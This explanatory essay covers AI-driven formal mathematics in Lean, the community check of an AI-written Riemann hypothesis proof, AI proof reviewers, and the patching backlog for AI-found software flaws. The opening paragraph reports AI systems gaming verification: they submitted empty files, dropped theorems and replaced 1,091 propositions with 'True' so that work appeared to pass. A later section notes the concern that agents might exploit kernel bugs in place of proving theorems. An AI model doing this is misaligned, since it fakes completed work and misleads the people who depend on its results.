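
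AI systems have produced much cruder failures than these. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) at first counted a formalization as successful if it compiled, and the first five were all empty files. When empty files no longer counted, the system wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem, and it proved only one direction of an "if and only if". In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents translated a large verified program into Lean, and the first full audit found 1,091 propositions that they had replaced with "True", which anyone can prove. The project had also seemed to build without errors, but only because its main file didn't load any of the translated code.

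### Translating proofs with AI

Until recently, translating a serious proof into Lean took a team of specialists several years. Autoformalization, in which AI does the translation, was unreliable as late as May 2026, when Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* calls the result "riddled with errors".

Fermat's Last Theorem was the first big success. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes on Xena, had been leading a project to formalize it since 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude completed a formal proof in 11 days in September, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while Buzzard's project had been formalizing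 a more modern proof.

By 9 November, Anthropic researchers could do the same job in 30 hours, about a ninth of the time. These are elapsed times, so running more agents at once may explain some of the improvement. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force took 88 hours to find and 17 hours to formalize and check.

In early November the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are for whole numbers, and the theorem lists them all. The original proof, by many authors, runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine notes that no human had fully understood it. Along the way, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Referees had missed these errors, as had other mathematicians who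 used the papers over decades.

People had also struggled to check Harald Helfgott's long proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He announced it in 2013, had to correct it, and eventually needed more than 500 pages. A version written in Lean passed the computer check on 10 November 2026.

Checking a formalized proof doesn't always confirm the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. The formal theorem still holds. But an AI translating a written proof into Lean can get past a gap in the text by using a different argument, and readers of the paper may then believe that Lean has checked a step that was never formalized.

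### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, working with AI, published Lean code that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the code exploited a missing check in the kernel. Anyone who knew how to exploit it could have "proved" any statement.

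Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report. More worryingly, the false proof had also passed an older version of nanoda, a kernel that another programmer had written independently in a different language. That version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed the week before. Somebody using AI had therefore made a false proof that exploited two different bugs at once, which is much harder than exploiting one.

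In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a brief spike in kernel bugs that summer as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent given a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug instead of a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to.

He responded by building a kernel called con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under his supervision. The argument is a little circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, but a bug in the official kernel would undermine the proof only if the proof happened to rely on that bug.

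A proof about con-leche's code also can't rule out faults in the software that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, to make a kernel called con-ron. Rust's equivalent software is unlikely to have the same faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, added in October, that rechecks a proof with four kernels: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean.

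### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

These tools were about a month old when Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, more than any team of referees could have read. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code and a short note.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

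1. Does the formal statement match the mathematical one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first question was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before. Specialists had examined it at leisure, and nobody could have tailored it to this proof. Besides the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), the statement has to exclude the number 1, because the zeta function is undefined there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

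The second question took computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof in September, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported successful builds within a day. One of them was Andrew Sutherland of MIT. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the time at which each of his checks finished on 20 November:

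| Check | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|
| All 175,187 files compile | 16:43 |
| Lean's own kernel accepts every file | about 18:17 |
| nanoda accepts the proof | 19:05 |
| con-leche accepts the proof and matches the statements | 21:19 |
| lean4lean accepts every file | about 21:55 |

Con-leche took only three and a quarter minutes. Sutherland used a newer version of it because the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one definition in the proof.

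Buzzard's third question is meant to catch a different trick from the first. A file can contain a theorem with the right name while a definition somewhere among the other 175,186 files has changed what that name means. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and loads only Mathlib. Two programs, con-leche and Comparator, then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was identical to the one in the volunteers' file. Lean's developers had launched Comparator only in June.

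The volunteers answered the fourth question by running several kernels on an exported copy of the proof, which contains no commands that could interfere with the checking. This was a sensible precaution because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed on 21 November. It certifies that the statement and proof are correct and that all four of Buzzard's criteria are met. The whole process took about a day, whereas referees spent years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

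The proof didn't need to be so long. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), who had also checked the long version, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version passed all his checks the next day, with six kernels accepting it after five hours. A second proof in different code makes any undetected error even less likely, though the certainty of the result didn't depend on it.

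### What people still have to read

A reader needs to inspect only two of the 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. One states the generalized theorems, and the other connects them and Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis to their proofs.

Most new theorems need more reading than this, because Mathlib doesn't yet define everything they mention. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the Lean code behind the ten results that OpenAI published in August. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, so a reader could skip more than 99.7% of the code. But the statements introduced 218 new definitions, about six for each of the 38 theorems they supported. Somebody has to decide whether each one matches what specialists mean by the term.

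The longest of these statements, about finding the nearest point in a grid-like arrangement, includes its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP. The statement that nonsofic groups exist needs only three new definitions. Kallel and El Louadi think the right expert could read a typical statement in an afternoon but might need days to judge it. They also found that OpenAI's records listed the code as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI had done this judging instead of a human specialist.

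One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, led to a public dispute. A critic argued that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the statement explicitly includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked that the groups have it, and the critic is wrong about that point. Kallel and El Louadi nevertheless present the dispute as one that reading the statement can't settle. The 21 other definitions could still deserve a specialist's attention.

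The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions affect the meaning of Axiom's theorem. Many of them describe the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. The proof is good evidence that no definition fails to describe the real group, because the list would then be missing a group and the theorem would be false. But it would not rule out a definition so loose that it covered extra groups, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

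People make mistakes like this too, even when they take great care, as Hales's team did with its formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Kallel and El Louadi recount a later observation that one of the team's statements bounds the density of spheres inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c can be different for each arrangement. The team meant to prove a stronger theorem, with a single c for all arrangements. The conjecture still follows from the weaker one, because c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, whatever c is, and leaves the same limit of about 74%.

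### Can AI check the statements too?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that a machine can never take over the job of judging whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. A program can only compare one formal statement with another, so somebody would first have to translate the mathematicians' question into a formal statement, and then somebody would have to check that translation. The final check must therefore be made by a person.

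This does show that no one can *prove* a translation faithful, but the judge could still be a language model rather than a human. The model can read the question in English and the statement in Lean, as a person would, and researchers can measure how often it judges correctly.

So far AI can judge fairly well how completely Lean code covers a paper, but not well enough to work unsupervised. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked models to do this for each definition and theorem in a paper. On 98 items from three projects, two models agreed with the human verdict about 92% of the time, so a mathematician who relied on them would be misled on about one item in twelve.

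Writing faithful statements seems harder. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that translates theorems from theoretical computer science and reviews the meaning of its own translations. Nearly all of its 143 statements compiled, but only 57–62% were faithful, depending on the model. The system ran on freely available models weaker than the leading ones. Even so, it completed Lean proofs for three results that OpenAI had left unverified in its October release.

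Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) re-examines 54 AI-written statements that compiled but failed a review of their meaning. Lean could prove four of them equivalent to statements that human reviewers had accepted for the same theorems. In another case, the accepted version was a literal translation of a sentence that was false as written, while the rejected one added the condition needed to make it true. It isn't obvious which of those two should count as faithful.

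One practical test of a definition is to prove simple facts that should follow from it. If Lean can prove that 9 is prime under someone's definition of a prime number, the definition is wrong. AI can produce many such tests. Reviewing definitions should also get easier as libraries grow, because later theorems can reuse a definition that specialists have already examined. For now, there is still a lot to review. In November, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

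A paper's Lean code may also omit its main theorem, so this is worth checking. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems from October that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that proves only a lesser result from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that this code proved the main theorems, but someone who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

### AI reviewers for written proofs

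Mathematicians still write most proofs in prose. An AI reviewer can read these without translating them into a formal language, but its verdict doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. The simplest method is to ask a model whether a proof is correct. Asking it many times and counting the votes works somewhat better, but extra votes eventually stop helping because the model keeps missing the same mistakes.

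Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a reviewer called OSVerify that separates finding mistakes from confirming them. Confirming a suspected mistake should be easier, because it means examining one specific objection rather than searching the whole proof. When the team asked a model to judge entire solutions to research problems, it scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.90 when it judged specific objections.

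OSVerify's first component, the proposer, looks for possible errors. It reads the whole proof, splits it in half, splits the halves again, and examines every piece with the full proof available for context. The second component, the validator, checks each possible error separately, several times. Each time, it judges whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator is sufficiently confident that at least one error is serious.

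The main danger is that a long list of objections will sink a good proof. If the validator wrongly confirmed just 1% of baseless objections, a sound proof that attracted 50 of them would fail about 40% of the time. Nie and colleagues therefore fix the share of correct proofs that they are willing to lose, and then measure how many wrong ones the system can reject. They also trained the validator to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. With at most 5% of correct solutions lost, one small model rejected these shares of the wrong solutions on three benchmarks:

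| Method | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

On average, people would have to review 46% fewer wrong solutions than with voting, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. The benefit is clearest when correct solutions are rare. If 5% of an AI's attempts at research problems were right, an expert with no filter would read 20 attempts for each correct one. At the rates for FirstProof-Eval, the closest of the three to real research, voting would reduce this to about 14 and OSVerify to about nine.

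That is a large saving, but the trained version still accepts 38% of the wrong research solutions. Experts can use OSVerify to decide what to read first, but it can't replace them. Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's own ability, so a stronger model might do much better on the same test.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory paper in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested how to fix it. Shurui Liu, a Stanford mathematician who helped develop OSVerify, chose this example to illustrate the system's strengths, so it isn't evidence of how often OSVerify would beat the newer models.

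The developers also ran OSVerify, this time with GPT-6 Astra, on 11 of OpenAI's preprints. It found mistakes in every one, and OpenAI's internal model had overlooked them. This suggests that OpenAI's early withdrawals and repairs covered only a small part of the October manuscripts with errors. If the 11 papers were a random sample, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least three-quarters of the release contained mistakes. However, a mistake does not always invalidate a result. Axiom found errors in 47 published papers by human mathematicians, and none of them invalidated the classification theorem.

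AI models can also help find problems in a long manuscript before any referee has finished reading it. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. A colleague of Vakil's had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of different AI models.

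## What is left to do once a proof is known to be correct?

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. Mathematicians still have to explain the proof, relate it to what they already know, and look for a better one that they can teach. They disagree about how much of a theorem's value depends on this work. The Riemann hypothesis is a good test because mathematicians could use the theorem in other results immediately, even though the main written explanations available by early December each left out part of the proof.

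### From the first proof to the right one

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his Congress lecture, Tao (2026) divides problem solving into five stages. AI is speeding up the first two, finding a proof and verifying it. The other three make up most of what he calls digestion, and he expects unfinished work to pile up at each.

The third stage is exposition. A good author describes the strategy, shows where the difficulty lies and says which ideas are new. Tao finds that AI writing tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Claude's 250,000-page write-up of the Riemann proof is an extreme case. Alpöge found that its first theorem began by explaining that a number different from 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. Tao also thinks a proof can be too polished. When people struggle with a step, they often leave an apologetic remark or an unusually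 careful lemma, from which readers know to slow down.

The fourth stage is publication. Editors and referees judge whether a correct result deserves attention, and other mathematicians begin to use it in their own work. Tao thinks AI could filter out submissions with missing citations or incoherent writing, but he doesn't believe journals can do without human referees.

He calls the last and slowest stage canonicalization. Mathematicians restate the theorem in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the "right" one, and put it in textbooks. For example, Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation. Students now learn this as a consequence of Galois theory, which also gives a test for whether such a formula can solve a given equation.

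Tao suggests authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete until someone can explain it, even if a computer has checked it. Alpöge's proof didn't meet this standard when he released it, since he admitted he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. He said he would try to understand the argument and write it up properly.

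Digesting a proof is slow partly because, like checking one, it brings little credit. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) expects this to change. In *Blog posts from 2026*, Karagila (2026) wrote in mid-November that most mathematicians he had talked to were in no rush to read OpenAI's October papers. More people might read them if doing so counted towards jobs and prizes.

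AI can also speed up some of the refereeing. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about 90 people and their coding agents checked Masullo's 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis. Within ten days, faster than any journal works, they had translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. But finding a fatal flaw is a more definite task than deciding what a correct proof can teach people.

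### Is a proof that nobody understands progress?

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a minute to follow. If you multiply the primes in any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. A reader who follows this knows why the theorem is true without having to trust anyone else.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and learn from. Someone who relies on a Lean certificate has to trust the software and the people who ran it. That trust may be well founded, but the certificate doesn't explain why the theorem holds or provide an idea to try on another problem. The mathematician William Thurston took a similar view of his profession in 1994, writing, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026).

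Cohn goes nearly as far, calling an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers with a + b = c. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, and observes that it has had little impact because other mathematicians can't fully understand it.

Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture doesn't separate understanding from correctness, because its correctness is also in dispute. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in the argument in 2018, and most number theorists don't regard the conjecture as proved. If a faithful version of the argument passed Lean's checks, they could start using the conjecture that day, even if they still couldn't understand the papers.

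Mathematicians have long relied on theorems that no one person understands, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which they cited for decades before Axiom formalized it. But somebody had understood each part of that proof, while there may be large parts of the Riemann proof that no human has read.

Some AI results have been much easier to digest. Nine mathematicians simplified the disproof of the unit distance conjecture to a few pages. Tao posted a "digestion" of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites, two days after Alpöge presented it. De Toffoli and Duede's objection therefore applies to some very long proofs, not to AI mathematics in general.

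The dispute over whether to call the Riemann code a "proof" is partly about the word, and it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. It is more useful to ask what people can do with a theorem whose proof they don't understand.

### Using a theorem without its method

Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, hundreds of theorems can now drop that assumption. In 1997, for example, Deshouillers, Effinger, te Riele and Zinoviev assumed the generalized hypothesis to prove a theorem about sums of three primes, which Helfgott later proved without it. Their work now gives an independent proof. It requires only that the hypothesis be true, so it holds even though people don't yet understand why the hypothesis is true.

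A correct proof can still have little practical effect. One standard test for whether a number n is prime repeats a calculation with different starting values, called bases. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, trying every base up to 2(ln n)² gives a certain answer, but for a 300-digit number that means almost a million bases. Programs instead try a few dozen random ones. With 40 random bases, the chance of accepting a number that isn't prime is at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion. A proof of the hypothesis would guarantee the longer test's answer, but few programmers would want a much slower test to remove such a small chance of error.

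The proof doesn't make online banking less secure, because an attacker who had a code-breaking method that relied on the hypothesis could have used it without waiting for a proof. In general, proving something that experts already believed and used changes little outside mathematics. The proof's method could matter more, because it might solve problems whose answers nobody knows.

Mathematicians who know a theorem is true still need the method of its proof when they want to prove something the theorem doesn't cover. Henry Cohn had tried for years to find the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions before Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in 2016. A week later she, Cohn and three others used her method to solve it in 24 dimensions.

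The Riemann proof has a similar limit. In 1967 Christopher Hooley studied primes such as 7, for which the decimal digits of 1/p repeat only after p − 1 places (1/7 = 0.142857…). He proved that there are infinitely many such primes, but his proof assumes the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions than Alpöge and Claude's theorem covers. Someone still has to extend their method or find another to remove that assumption.

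One case suggests that AI may be able to build on a method before mathematicians have digested it. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom extended the Riemann method to families of number fields, which are number systems larger than the fractions. The result still depends on three published theorems.

Outside mathematics, understanding probably matters more. Tao argues that many applications become feasible only after people have fully digested the underlying theory. Cohn adds that non-mathematicians often ask questions whose answers wouldn't help them much, so applied mathematics needs people who understand both the problem and the tools. An AI system that understood an engineer's needs could do some of this work, but neither essay gives evidence of how well current systems do it.

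### Why is the Riemann hypothesis true?

McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard from a news report published on 24 November: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." But mathematicians had an outline by then, and one can describe the main idea without the details.

An exact formula expresses a weighted count of the primes up to y as a smooth main term plus a wave for each nontrivial zero of the zeta function. If a zero has real part β, its wave grows in proportion to yᵝ. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is 1/2 for all of these zeros, which would mean that no wave grows faster than √y. If one zero had real part 0.6 instead, its yᵝ would be 10¹² at y = 10²⁰, compared with 10¹⁰ for a zero with real part 1/2.

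Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate puts a ceiling only slightly higher than √y on a combination of such prime sums, over very long stretches from Y to Y³ᐟ², for Y as large as one likes. Since a wave goes up as well as down, a zero with β above 1/2 would eventually push the sum through the ceiling, so there can be no such zero. The zeta function's symmetry pairs any zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

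The hard part is proving the ceiling. Alpöge says his argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each point accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 points, and more repeats at each point would lower that ceiling.

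Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because detecting them involves taking derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for another repeat. For a prime sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, and Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

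Several people have tried to fill in this outline. Rubinstein had AI models write a long guide in the style of classical number theory, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State used Claude to draft a shorter account. Luke Sernau and colleagues included a reading guide with their readable edition of the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on Sernau's version.

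| Account | Available | Form | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein | 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Sernau and colleagues | 25 November | 300,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Adriazola | By 30 November | 73 pages | A list of steps taken on trust |
| Holtz | 2 December | Short paper | The key arithmetic bound |

The shorter Lean proof is a rewrite of the original argument, so it doesn't give a different reason why the theorem is true. Rubinstein and Holtz both clarify where the difficulty lies, but neither proves the arithmetic estimate. Tao's "right proof" would presumably make that estimate look natural.

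On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Few of OpenAI's October papers are likely to draw an audience like that.

### Are good problems running out?

In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) worries about the supply of promising problems, whose solutions would lead to new ideas, rather than the supply of problems overall. He points out that there are infinitely many problems, of unlimited difficulty, and that most of those at the current frontier remain unsolved.

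Mathematicians look for these partly by noticing which problems are easy and which are hard. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon on 8 September that AI had reduced these differences in difficulty in many areas, without leaving a clear boundary between what AI can and can't solve. He blamed this partly on companies that don't disclose their failures. Publishing failures would help, but the results would go out of date quickly, as the rapid progress on Epoch's Erdős conjectures showed.

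Tao also warned that people were mining good problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He now feared that even a rumour about somebody's project could prompt a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. Mathematicians would then have a reason to keep their best ideas secret.

A dispute that week made the danger seem real. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Tristan Buckmaster announced a result with Alpöge about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids and accused OpenAI of serious misconduct. The next day, OpenAI announced its related Navier–Stokes result. Days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published the Fields Medal winners' open letter objecting to the use of open problems as benchmarks.

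Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians in general have become more secretive, and one dispute doesn't show that they have. Secrecy isn't new, since Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem largely in secret for seven years.

Thurston's own career is a closer precedent. In the 1970s he solved problems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began leaving the field. He later wrote that people were advising each other to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". Many questions remained, but his papers had not given others enough understanding to pursue them. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the ideas, and many people joined him.

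If Thurston was right about the cause, explaining AI solutions better could make them less damaging. Tao doesn't think the companies are trying hard enough. In late November, he said they do only "some minimal cleanup" (Faisal, 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*).

### Litt's library of every proof

Daniel Litt is more hopeful. In *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, an essay from February 2026, he imagines that superintelligent AIs have built a library containing every possible proof. A human mathematician could read any of the books but never write a new one. Litt doesn't think mathematics would end there, and he said he expected to do the best work of his life with AI tools.

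In the September interview, Li and Litt discussed what the models still lacked, including intuition and the ability to build theories and identify the right questions. Those weaknesses may not last, but the library argument doesn't depend on them, because it assumes that AI has already found every proof. Readers would still have to decide which theorems they cared about and work to understand them. The argument doesn't settle whether anybody would pay them for this.

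## What happens to a software flaw after an AI finds it?

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but a flaw remains a danger until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Maintainers also still have to decide which flaws matter. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight.

CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, divides the work of handling flaws into four stages: scanning for them, triage, writing and releasing fixes, and installing those fixes. It expects the backlog to move from each stage to the next. Its projects first fell behind on triage. Then Kubernetes, a large project for running applications across many servers, began to fall behind on writing fixes too.

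### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. Within a month, according to Anthropic, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November covers the company's own search of open-source software:

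| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 | – |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
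| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

Maintainers received 63% of the reports without outside review, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. The number of reported findings is 85% of the number confirmed, but because many of the reported findings were unreviewed, this isn't the share of confirmed flaws that reached a maintainer.

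Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to pass on. About 28,000 other candidates had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported. Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious, so the 94.2% confirmation rate may not hold for the rest.

### What the counts include

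The 6,009 true positives include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers may decline to fix a bug because normal use rarely reaches the affected code, or because the attack is outside the program's threat model (the attacks it should withstand). CNCF gives the example of a program that only an administrator can run, where a report that the user can take privileged actions is accurate but doesn't describe a vulnerability.

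The firms can also be wrong, and Anthropic often learns what the maintainers think only after it has sent the report. It therefore considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact, although that number takes longer to grow. The count probably misses some patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory and Anthropic has to search for those fixes itself. Anthropic also counts a patch as soon as the maintainers release it, even if few people have installed it.

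Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that removing duplicates in November lowered the total number of reports, the number acknowledged, and the number sent without outside review. Maintainers had therefore replied to some reports that Anthropic no longer counts. The number sent after outside review did not fall, which suggests that most of the duplicates had skipped that review, although new reports could have hidden a small drop.

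### Five months of patching

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a post to a security mailing list, Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith quotes the dashboard's first published totals of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches as of 22 May. By November, reports had tripled and patches had risen more than sixfold. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6.1% to 12.4%, but the number without one grew from 1,499 to 4,458.

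Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and its policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details. It probably didn't know about some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The first reason explains much less now. By 2 November, every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws in that group, about 970 of the group's flaws would still have no known patch, minus any that Anthropic has since withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

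Anthropic also said in May that a serious bug took two weeks on average to patch. This is compatible with so few patches because the average leaves out bugs that haven't been patched yet. If one project fixes its bug in two weeks and seven others still haven't fixed theirs after five months, the average is two weeks.

Companies can patch their own code faster than open-source projects can. Business customers used an Anthropic security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after its release. Anthropic says open-source fixes are slower largely because they have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The customers' speed suggests that delays often come from steps other than writing the patch.

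### Two critics and the later figures

The security technologist Bruce Schneier criticized the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

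Anthropic keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, examined the ledger in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026). He found on 9 June that it listed 27 fixed flaws and had barely changed since its launch, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic revealing them.

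About five months into Project Glasswing, the number of patches on the dashboard (421) still didn't match the number of fixed findings in the ledger (202), according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Under its disclosure rules, Anthropic names the project and the flaw only when the disclosure window closes, often about 45 days after a patch, which could explain part of the difference. Infrequent updates probably explain some of it too.

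Outsiders can now check much more. By November the dashboard listed more than 90 public CVE records, including one for a FreeBSD flaw that Garrity had found missing in June. One of the most serious flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have patched it.

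The ledger also contains a hash of each finding, a short code that changes if the text does. When Anthropic later publishes the text, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the earlier entry. A match shows that the description hasn't changed, but not that the flaw was important.

Garrity doubted Anthropic's true positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. The November correction showed that he was right to suspect the totals. But a duplicate can still be a real bug, and the true positive rate has since risen to 94.2%, so the duplicates are weak evidence that the firms were confirming flaws that didn't exist.

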